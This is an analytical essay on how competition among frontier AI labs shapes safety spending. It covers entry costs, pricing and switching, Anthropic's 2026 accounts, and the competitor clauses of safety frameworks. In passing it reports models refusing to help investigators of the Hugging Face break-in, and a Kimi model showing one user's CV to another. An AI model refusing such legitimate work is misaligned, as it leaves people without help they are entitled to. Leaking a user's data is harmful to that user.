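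Data costs less than computing, and most of the money spent on it cannot be recovered. Anyone can collect text from the public web, but some of the most useful material is private or under copyright. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books, more than any known training run had cost. Developers can also learn from how customers use their models. A lab that left the market would lose that source of data, even if it kept the data it had bought.

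Distribution protects incumbents more among consumers than among businesses. ChatGPT had over 100 million weekly users within a year of its release, and xAI could promote its models to an existing audience on Musk's social network X. Business customers are easier to win over, and Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's business customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

That makes entry easier and would help a lab returning after an absence. Anthropic is trying to change that by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. As Stiglitz's example of long contracts showed, newcomers can then compete only for customers whose contracts are about to end.

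### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the best public models of the time. Many people took from its technical report that building such a model cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had used 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia's H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

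DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the sum left out its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. The sum also excludes salaries and assumes that chips are available for only as long as the work lasts. The work took about eight weeks on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, but a company that does research all year needs chips all year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history. If the final run used a tenth of the research computing, as at OpenAI, the computing for V3 alone would have cost about $56 million.

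DeepSeek spent far less than OpenAI, even when all its costs are counted. Most of a leader's research computing goes on finding out what works, and a follower that already knows can skip much of that search. Suppose a leader spends $4.5 billion on exploration and $500 million on the final run. If published papers and open-weight models save a follower four-fifths of the exploration cost (an invented figure), it pays $1.4 billion for a similar model. Epoch AI also argues that a competitor could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

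Distillation saves money on training data because a follower no longer has to pay experts to write good answers or use a lot of computing power to have a model find them by trial and error.

Distillation works only while there is a stronger model to copy, so it can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. Leaders can also slow the copying, for example by hiding the reasoning a model writes before it answers. To take the lead, a follower has to do its own exploratory research, and its costs then begin to resemble the leader's.

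### Whether economists expected a monopoly

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), written when GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model, described strong forces towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs a great deal but serving each extra customer costs little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Shortages of talent, data and computing power also favour monopoly. The paper suggested regulating the winners somewhat like public utilities. It also described a possible safety benefit, since a dominant firm would face less pressure to release products early and have more reason to take the risks into account.

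A year later, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, according to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). Competition was fierce, and many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. Korinek and Vipra still expected economies of scale to favour concentration, but they took xAI's rapid rise as a sign of "how contestable the market for frontier AI systems is" for anyone willing to spend enough.

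Korinek and Vipra used "contestable" more loosely than Baumol did, because a firm that can afford to enter may not recover much of what it spends. The count of 16 labs is weaker evidence of open competition than it looks, because the labs were measured against GPT-4, which was 20 months old by then and which OpenAI had replaced several times. Korinek and Vipra listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic at the top of the rankings, and the same four companies led Stanford HAI's comparison in March 2026.

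Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, expected concentration for a different reason. They thought incumbents would be protected by their control of complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the invention itself. The main examples were computing power and private data. They expected newcomers to build applications on top of the incumbents' models, much as small developers write apps for smartphones. They doubted that patents or secrecy would keep innovative firms out for long, and cited a leaked Google memo from May 2023 which argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat".

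They also listed AI safety expertise among the assets early leaders would build up. If customers or regulators came to demand it, a safety-focused lab's spending on safety would protect its position, whereas in Baumol's theory the same spending attracts entrants.

The prediction that established giants would confine newcomers to applications has come half true. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as start-ups, and in November 2026 they held the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index. But each needed billions of dollars from the giants, and Anthropic still rents much of its computing power from them. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel warned in 2024 that rising training costs would push start-ups into such partnerships.

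Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open competition was a "rogue" giant that gave its models away, and Meta seemed willing to do that. By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing. Azoulay and colleagues may have underestimated how much competition would come from outside the United States.

### Who got in, who left and who came back

| Company | What happened | Backing |
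|---|---|---|
| xAI | Started in March 2023 and ranked third by November 2024 | About $12 billion raised in 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Started in 2023 and drew worldwide attention with R1 in January 2025 | The hedge fund High-Flyer |
| Moonshot | Started in 2023, lost ground to DeepSeek in early 2025, had the best open-weight model by late 2026 | Over $1 billion raised in early 2024, with Alibaba as the main investor |
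| 01.AI | Started in 2023 and gave up large-scale pretraining by January 2025 | Private investors, at a valuation of $1 billion in 2023 |
| Google | Fell behind after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and briefly led the rankings in August 2024 | Its own search business |
| Meta | Disappointed with Llama 4 in April 2025 and announced in October 2026 that it had caught up | Its own advertising business |

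xAI is the clearest case of a newcomer reaching the front. Its Grok-2 model entered the top three 17 months after the company began. In February 2025 it released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated had used more than 10^26 calculations in training. xAI got there by spending heavily, with a founder who could raise billions before the company had much revenue. DeepSeek and Moonshot spent less and came close to the front without taking the lead.

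Anthropic entered the market when doing so cost less. Mowshowitz estimates that it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, so it had used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money. A company starting now couldn't easily do the same. Anthropic grew with the market and paid for much of its later development from sales, but a newcomer would need a competitive model before it could sell much.

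01.AI's exit shows that a company can afford the final training run for one good model but not the succession of better models it needs to keep up. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in late 2024 that the company had trained its Yi-Lightning model for about $3 million, less than DeepSeek's widely cited figure. In November of that year, Korinek and Vipra counted 01.AI among the labs close behind the leaders. Within about two months, it had stopped training very large models and moved part of its team into a joint laboratory with Alibaba. It later built products on DeepSeek's models.

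When Google set out to catch up, its researchers had already invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it made its own AI chips. It merged its two research groups in 2023, and its parent company, Alphabet, invested $52.5 billion in 2024, mostly in servers and data centres. Even so, Google needed about 20 months to reach the top of the rankings, and OpenAI retook first place soon afterwards. Google did not set a record on Epoch AI's index until it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

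Meta's return is more recent and less certain. After Llama 4, it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead its AI work. On 12 October 2026, 18 months after Llama 4, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced models with "state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agentic tasks", which are jobs that a model carries out over many steps. Bell (2026) reported the broader claim in *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. Muse Wonder did not take the record on Epoch AI's index from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which held it until Anthropic passed it in November. Two weeks after the launch, Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale to pay for AI, according to a headline in Radar Digital.

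Both companies that returned to the frontier had enormous profits from another business to pay for it. None of the independent companies in the table has left the frontier and come back. Moonshot recovered from a bad year, but it was competing among the followers and had money from Alibaba. OpenAI and Anthropic have both lost first place and regained it, so an independent lab can recover from being a few months behind. But neither stopped training while it was behind, and both had large technology companies as investors.

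This sample is small and unrepresentative. The start-ups that left the race did so because they were short of money or customers, and some lost their teams in the process. No well-funded lab has stepped back by choice, kept its researchers and then tried to return. Such a lab would have a better chance than 01.AI, but nobody knows how much better.

### What stepping back would mean

At the frontier, the evidence fits the grid's cell for short leads and costly entry, which mobile networks illustrated. The leaders overtake one another every few months, but almost no newcomer could match their research budgets and contracts. xAI's success shows that entry is still possible, but an entrant that failed would lose billions of dollars.

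Among companies a few months behind the frontier, leads are also short, but entry is much cheaper, and many companies can soon reach any fixed level of ability. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. This tier fits the cell with short leads and cheap entry, although entry can still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and 01.AI could not keep up even at this tier.

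A safety-focused lab could therefore spend much less by dropping a few months behind the frontier and staying there. It would still have strong models to study, but it would not be keeping a careless company out of a leading position.

Returning to the front would be harder, because the lab would have to keep its researchers and reserve computing power well in advance, while its models were earning less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in.

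Anthropic's contracts give a rough idea of how long it could wait. At the end of September 2026 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If its revenue stopped, and payments after the first year were spread evenly, that would cover its computing and other purchase commitments for about 20 months, roughly the time Google took to reach the top of the rankings. Salaries would shorten that period, but some customers would stay and Anthropic could cancel some agreements, so the money would probably last longer. However, the payments rise from about $6 billion a month in the first year to almost $10 billion a month after that, and Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them.

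The contracts that protect Anthropic from newcomers also commit it to growth, so each new agreement makes it more expensive for Anthropic to step back from the frontier.

If Anthropic gave up its computing capacity, much of it would go back to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which could use it for their own models or rent it to OpenAI. This supports Karnofsky's view that existing competitors would absorb what a departing lab left behind. Anthropic could delay this by keeping the chips and using them for safety research on its existing models, but only for as long as it could pay the rent.

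## Whether a lead earns money that could pay for safety

Anthropic's contracts commit it to growth, so it has to fund extra safety work from profit. A lead provides that money only if customers pay more for the best model than the model costs to build and run.

In the summer of 2026, the best models did sell at higher prices. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists what developers charged per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. He also gives the cost of running each model through the tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index:

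| Model | Price per million tokens written | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, followed by Kimi K3. The tests cost more than twice as much on Fable 5 as on Kimi K3, and about eight times as much as on GLM-5.2. Some of the difference may reflect higher running costs, so these prices alone don't prove that a lead is profitable.

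### Why prices might fall to cost

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, doubt that developers can keep charging much more than it costs to run their models. They start from the Bertrand paradox, in which companies with the same product and the same costs undercut one another until the price equals marginal cost. At that price, no developer earns back what it spent on training.

They think AI fits these conditions unusually well. At least three companies have models of similar quality, and public benchmarks make this easy to see. The companies spend similar amounts on training, can serve customers almost anywhere and can change their prices freely. Customers can switch with little effort because they can use software that sends each request to whichever supplier they prefer.

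Narayanan and Kapur also looked at six older industries that needed a lot of capital, including railways and airlines. Most companies that built the infrastructure ended up with thin profits. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as profit. If AI companies kept 5 percent, they would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue to recover a projected investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion within five years. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar instead attributes the low profits of railways, electricity and telecoms to regulation.

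They think the way out is to sell products that customers can't easily leave. A coding assistant or an AI "digital worker" accumulates a company's documents, settings and working habits, which a competitor's model would lack. Business software companies have used this kind of dependence to sustain gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. SemiAnalysis argues that scarce computing power is another reason to expect good margins, but Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage will pass.

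### How easily customers leave

Taboga thinks customers are already fairly reluctant to switch models. Part of his evidence comes from a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens there, although open-weight models performed roughly 90 percent as well. Taboga writes that closed models cost about six times as much, but the average prices he quotes, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, differ by a factor of eight. He infers that users are paying for reliability and integration with their other software, and to avoid the trouble of switching.

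The last part of that inference is weak, because switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter. Customers who pay eight times as much there may find the closed model better at their work, since the 10 percent of performance that open models lack could decide whether a program runs. If so, they are paying for the lead and will stop when a rival catches up.

Later data support that reading. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23 percent in July, even though traffic to those models nearly tripled. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But OpenRouter probably attracts customers who like to shop around, so large companies with direct contracts may be slower to switch.

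Taboga's other evidence is how investors reacted to two Chinese models:

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Zhipu AI, which makes GLM | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI futures | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | No data | −1.8% |

DeepSeek R1 was very cheap, which made investors doubt that AI companies would need so many chips. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in both ability and price, and other Chinese labs with similar models had the largest losses in Taboga's comparison. He concludes that American labs have some protection because they sell a whole service, including tools, support and enough computing power to meet demand. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, matched much of the American models' ability but soon had to stop accepting new subscribers because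 it couldn't serve them all.

These price changes are weak evidence about switching. The Kimi K3 figures cover three days in July when chip stocks were already falling and the war with Iran had escalated again. The OpenAI and Anthropic futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, perhaps among few buyers and sellers. Taboga doesn't attribute the changes to the releases alone.

Narayanan and Kapur think customers who buy plain access to a model can switch easily, but expect switching to become harder as labs sell more complete products. Taboga thinks those products already protect the labs, so the two accounts differ mainly on timing. Records of individual customers' spending could show which is right if they covered plain access and products such as Claude Code separately, and showed how much business labs lost within a few months of a rival releasing a better or cheaper model.

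Anthropic's published figures aren't enough to establish whether a lead earns money that could pay for safety. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. But a customer's spending with OpenAI could have grown even more over the same period, for example twentyfold.

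If customers can easily switch between labs, a careful lab with a better model can gain them quickly, but a delay can lose them just as quickly. If switching is hard, the lab can fall behind for a while and keep most of its income. A careless lab can do the same, and its customers will be harder to win over.

### What the accounts show

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss. The first-quarter figures below come from subtracting second-quarter figures from Rijo's half-year totals.

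| 2026 | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | $974 million |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | −$567 million |

Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The donation charge did not use cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its much larger net losses are a poor measure of the business. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements.

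Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes donations and stock compensation, fell from 19 to 15 percent. Fifteen percent of the quarter's revenue is about $2.5 billion. That is a generous estimate of what the company could have added to its safety budget without cutting other spending, since stock compensation is a real cost to shareholders.

Anthropic's prices are still far above the cost of serving its customers. Kahn reported that computing for customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, only about 15 percent of revenue. The Bertrand paradox, in which competition drives prices down to cost, had clearly not taken effect by then. But Anthropic spends much of the difference on developing its next models, and Narayanan and Kapur compare this constant reinvestment to a treadmill. A lab could move some of that money to safety research, but it would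 risk falling behind.

The spending needed to stay at the frontier has become easier to afford. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that each dollar spent on computing and infrastructure, including training, brought in about 40 cents of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. With nearly $10 billion of such spending in the third quarter, the figure would have fallen to about $1.70.

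Growth also slowed in the third quarter, when Anthropic added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before. Mowshowitz thinks its models had become less attractive compared with OpenAI's. He says users disliked several recent versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right, this weaker position slowed Anthropic's revenue growth but did not stop it.

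Prices for any fixed level of ability keep falling. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score drops about 13-fold a year, which matches Roodman's figure of a 47 percent decline each quarter. At that pace, the cost roughly halves over 96 days, the median length of a lead on Epoch AI's index. A lab therefore has to keep releasing better models to keep charging high prices. Profits need not fall with prices, because the lab's own costs also fall and customers may buy more. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but higher usage more than made up for it.

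Figures for OpenAI are less complete. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) reports annualized revenue of $25 billion at the end of February 2026, or about $6.3 billion a quarter, compared with Anthropic's $4.7 billion in the first quarter. Cape Fear Advisors describe an OpenAI income statement in which close to half of $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which is also an investor. These numbers don't show whether OpenAI's position at the frontier was more or less profitable than Anthropic's.

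Anthropic can legally spend some of its income on people who aren't its customers. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much the company is willing to give up for safety.

### Earning money from a restricted model

A lab may also profit from restricting access to its best model. Besanson models a developer that sells model access to software companies while competing with them through its own application. The developer offers an ordinary model to all customers and reserves a stronger one for itself and a few partners.

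The developer's gain depends on how much better the stronger model is and what share of customers it excludes. Besanson finds that the gain rises with either one, as long as the other is above zero.

For example, suppose a developer's coding tool competes with nine others built on its model. In Besanson's demand formula, each tool's market share is its attractiveness divided by the total for all the tools plus 1, where the 1 stands for people who buy nothing. Let every tool have an attractiveness of 1, which doubles if it uses the stronger model, and keep prices fixed:

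| Who has the stronger model | Developer's market share | Share of each excluded tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| All ten tools | 9.5% | None excluded |
| The developer and one partner | 15.4% | 7.7% |

If everyone gets the stronger model, the developer's tool barely gains share, because its competitors improve too. Restricting access raises the tool's share to 15.4 percent, but the developer gives up the fees that the eight excluded companies would have paid for the model. Besanson does not calculate those fees, so the proof doesn't establish that restricting access is always more profitable.

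Besanson writes that ordinary competition won't erode this income while the developer keeps the stronger model restricted. This claim depends on his assumption that there is only one supplier. In practice, a rival could release an equally strong model within a few months and sell it to the excluded companies.

Restricting access to a stronger model can also benefit the public, if the model is dangerous and the restriction prevents enough harm. A careful lab could then earn money from a precaution, as Anthropic might with the hacking-capable model it offered to selected partners in Project Glasswing. But a lab that only wanted to weaken its competitors would restrict access in much the same way. Besanson would therefore require developers to publish their reasons for the restriction, admit everyone with a similar legitimate need, and say what would have to happen before a wider release. Admitting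 competitors makes the restriction easier to defend, but in his model it also reduces the profit.

### Whether buyers pay for safety

Buyers pay for some kinds of safety. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies need documented data handling, records they can audit and a supplier they can hold liable. Downloaded weights alone provide none of these. Such buyers also have reason to avoid models that act unpredictably. Moonshot has admitted that Kimi K3 can make unexpected decisions when instructions are unclear, and an earlier Kimi model showed one user's CV to someone else.

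All of these demands protect the buyer. A bank's purchasing rules can require a model to keep the bank's data private without requiring it to refuse to help a stranger design a weapon. In the safety-cost formula, a premium from buyers therefore supports only the precautions they value. Reliability and protection for third parties overlap, since a model that follows its operator's instructions is both more useful and easier to control. Buyers may therefore pay for some research that protects everyone, but they have less reason to pay for safeguards that only hinder them.

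The clearest example of a buyer reacting to restrictions that protect others was unfavorable to Anthropic. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan explains that the company had refused to allow some lawful uses, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand more protection in their contracts.

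The public may have reacted differently. Visits to Claude's website rose from 288 million in February to 722 million in March, according to traffic estimates that Besanson collected. Some of the new visitors may have approved of the refusal, but publicity or better products could also explain the rise. Visits bring in little money by themselves, and Besanson puts consumers' share of Anthropic's revenue at only about 20 percent.

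Safeguards can also make a model less useful to customers who care about safety. For example, American models refused to help the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

Unlike the buyers in Bartling and Weber's experiment, AI customers rarely know what harm a purchase might do to strangers. Insurance premiums could add the cost of that risk to the price of a careless developer's model, but Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. In that case, the price wouldn't include the full cost.

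A better test would offer businesses two equally capable and reliable models, one of which costs more but has stronger protections for third parties. The businesses' choices would show what those protections are worth to them.

### What a month's delay might cost

Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases. The cost of a delay depends on how many customers leave and how long they stay away.

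Suppose a lab with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, or about $5.7 billion a month, holds back a model for one more month of testing while a rival sells a better one. Using made-up percentages, customers who provide 2 percent of the lab's revenue leave at the start of the month under the first assumption, and customers who provide 20 percent leave under the second.

| Revenue lost | Customers return after a month | Customers stay away for a year |
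|---|---|---|
| 2 percent leave | $0.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 20 percent leave | $1.1 billion | $13.6 billion |

If switching is easy, many customers may leave, but they can return as soon as the new model is out, and the lab loses $1.1 billion. If switching is hard, few customers leave, but they may stay away for a year, and the lab loses a similar $1.4 billion. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion in the third quarter would cover either loss.

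The lab would lose the most money if customers could leave easily but not easily return, for instance because the rival signs them to long contracts. A loss of $13.6 billion would equal more than five quarters of that profit. The lab would save a little on serving customers but would still owe most of the rent on its computing power.

These figures leave out growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost 14 percent a month between the second and third quarters. If a delay also postponed a month of growth, it would cost about $0.8 billion in the first month even if no customers left, and the losses would continue until the lab caught up to where it would have been without the delay.

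A lab could reduce the cost by delaying only when no rival is about to release something better. Rivals' releases are hard to predict, as Anthropic found in November when OpenAI roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 about a week after it came out.

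## What developers have promised to do with a lead

Several developers have written safety frameworks that set out in advance how far they will hold back for safety and which capabilities call for which safeguards. These frameworks are good evidence of how much restraint a developer thinks competition will allow, because the people who write them know the company's finances and have studied its rivals. They are weaker evidence of what a developer will do when a rival is about to overtake it, because the developer can rewrite its framework at any time. Anthropic has rewritten its own several times, and the part about rivals has changed the most.

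### From an implied pause to a conditional one

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic wrote that this implied a commitment to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. The policy required no pause if the safeguards were ready in time.

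Anthropic could loosen these rules only in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. A commercial rival with poor safeguards would not have been enough. Anthropic would consult governments before acting and make its case in public as far as it could.

A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* widened the exception to cover a rival that had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The opening of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train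 or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argued that the risk to the world depends on every developer, and that if one stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy thus adopts the displacement premise. Anthropic added that it had not yet faced this choice between pausing and keeping up, but that the situation looked likely enough to prepare for.

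The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic thinks developers of such a model should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, that their own chief executive could not get around the safeguards, and that the model has no dangerous goals. On its own, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports. It wrote of the stricter recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

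Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. In April 2026 it said it remained free to pause in cases the policy does not cover, and by July it had added to the policy that it "would strongly consider" doing so. The July version, 3.4, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

### What remains of the pause

Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic's obligations depend on its competitors:

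| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it promises to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall safety | Yes, until it does |
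| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic promises that when it is clearly ahead, it will behave much like the leader in Armstrong's race model, which takes as much care as its lead allows.

A single careless competitor would release Anthropic from its promise to match careful ones. If each of four competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41 percent of the time. If every lab made the same promise and waited for evidence about the others, they could all stay careless without breaking it.

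Of these promises, only the one to adopt a competitor's better safeguard can apply when no lab has a lead and no model is highly capable yet. It could even cover a burdensome safeguard, if the competitor took on a similar burden to adopt it.

Short leads and cheap entry weaken different parts of the appendix. If leads are short, Anthropic will rarely be far enough ahead to have to wait. If entry is cheap, it will rarely have to match its competitors' caution, since each newcomer is one more company that has to be careful before that commitment applies. The appendix therefore restrains Anthropic most when leads are long and entry is costly, which is also when the case for a safety-focused lab is strongest.

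### Whether Anthropic would ever have to wait

A lead obliges Anthropic to wait only if the company has concluded that it has a highly capable model or is about to build one. In version 3.0 of its policy, this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead sets a threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the speed it would have without much help from AI, as long as automation plausibly explains much of the increase and progress seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, so doubling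 the speed would fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Neither test covers a dangerous lead in another field. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, but Appendix A did not require it to, since Anthropic had not judged any of its models to have passed the threshold for AI research.

It is hard to tell when AI research has reached that threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models to be low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97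 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go. Anthropic's promise to wait when it is in the lead applies only if it has a highly capable model or will "imminently" develop one, but the company did not tell investors which future models it meant or when it expected them.

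Anthropic would also need "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Public test scores can't provide that evidence. Claude Fable 5.2's apparent four-month lead, for example, lasted about a week.

Better evidence would come from inside rival companies, which have good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic also withholds such evidence. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. An evaluator with access to several labs could in principle tell the leader that it was ahead without revealing why. Anthropic has begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but its rivals would have to do the same and agree to the comparison.

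Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies, and will have to use its judgement. It has not promised to wait if it is unsure that it is ahead. It could instead have promised to wait unless it had evidence that a rival was close.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers can criticise the decision in public but can't block it. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models would be dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. The trust has no financial stake in the company and helps to choose the board.

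How long Anthropic would wait depends on what it counts as a "significant lead", which it has not defined. The longest delay is the length of the lead minus the shortest lead that counts as significant. The table applies two invented cut-offs to leads on Epoch AI's index:

| Lead | Longest delay if a lead must exceed 30 days | Longest delay if it must exceed 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 126 days | 96 days | 66 days |
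| Median record-holder, 96 days | 66 days | 36 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, 47 days | 17 days | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 23 days | None | None |

These leads are in general ability, and a lead in automating AI research might be longer or shorter. It could shrink quickly if the follower's research had sped up too, because a lab working at twice the normal pace would make 96 days' progress in 48 days.

Anthropic's recommendations for such a model would probably require security good enough to stop most attacks by the best state hackers. A lab could hardly build that from scratch even in 96 days, so it would need to do most of the work before it took the lead.

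### Rivals in other developers' policies

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to step aside for a careful project that is ahead of it. This promise is hard to apply when leads are short. Two careful labs a few weeks apart may both count as close to AGI, and the promise is little help in deciding which should stop.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works more like Anthropic's 2024 exception. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with a dangerous capability and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's exception did not include that last condition, though the condition is easy to meet if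 the other developer has almost no safeguards.

In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards lose much of their value unless every developer of similarly capable systems adopts them. It recommended these safeguards for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did. Anthropic moved to much the same position a year later.

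All three companies can therefore do less on safety if other developers do less. None of them is obliged to, but a single careless developer with a dangerous enough model could give all three a reason to. Cheap entry to the market makes such a developer more likely to appear, and it could influence the three companies even if it had few customers.

### The dispute over the dropped pause

Karnofsky defended the new policy on the day Anthropic released it. He argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that many people had understood the policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also asked critics to judge the changes on their merits. He wrote that "it should be hard to change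 good policies for bad reasons," but he fears that if changing any policy is hard, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes.

Mowshowitz replied in two posts. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he gave Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argued that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them would make it harder for labs and governments to trust Anthropic and coordinate with one another.

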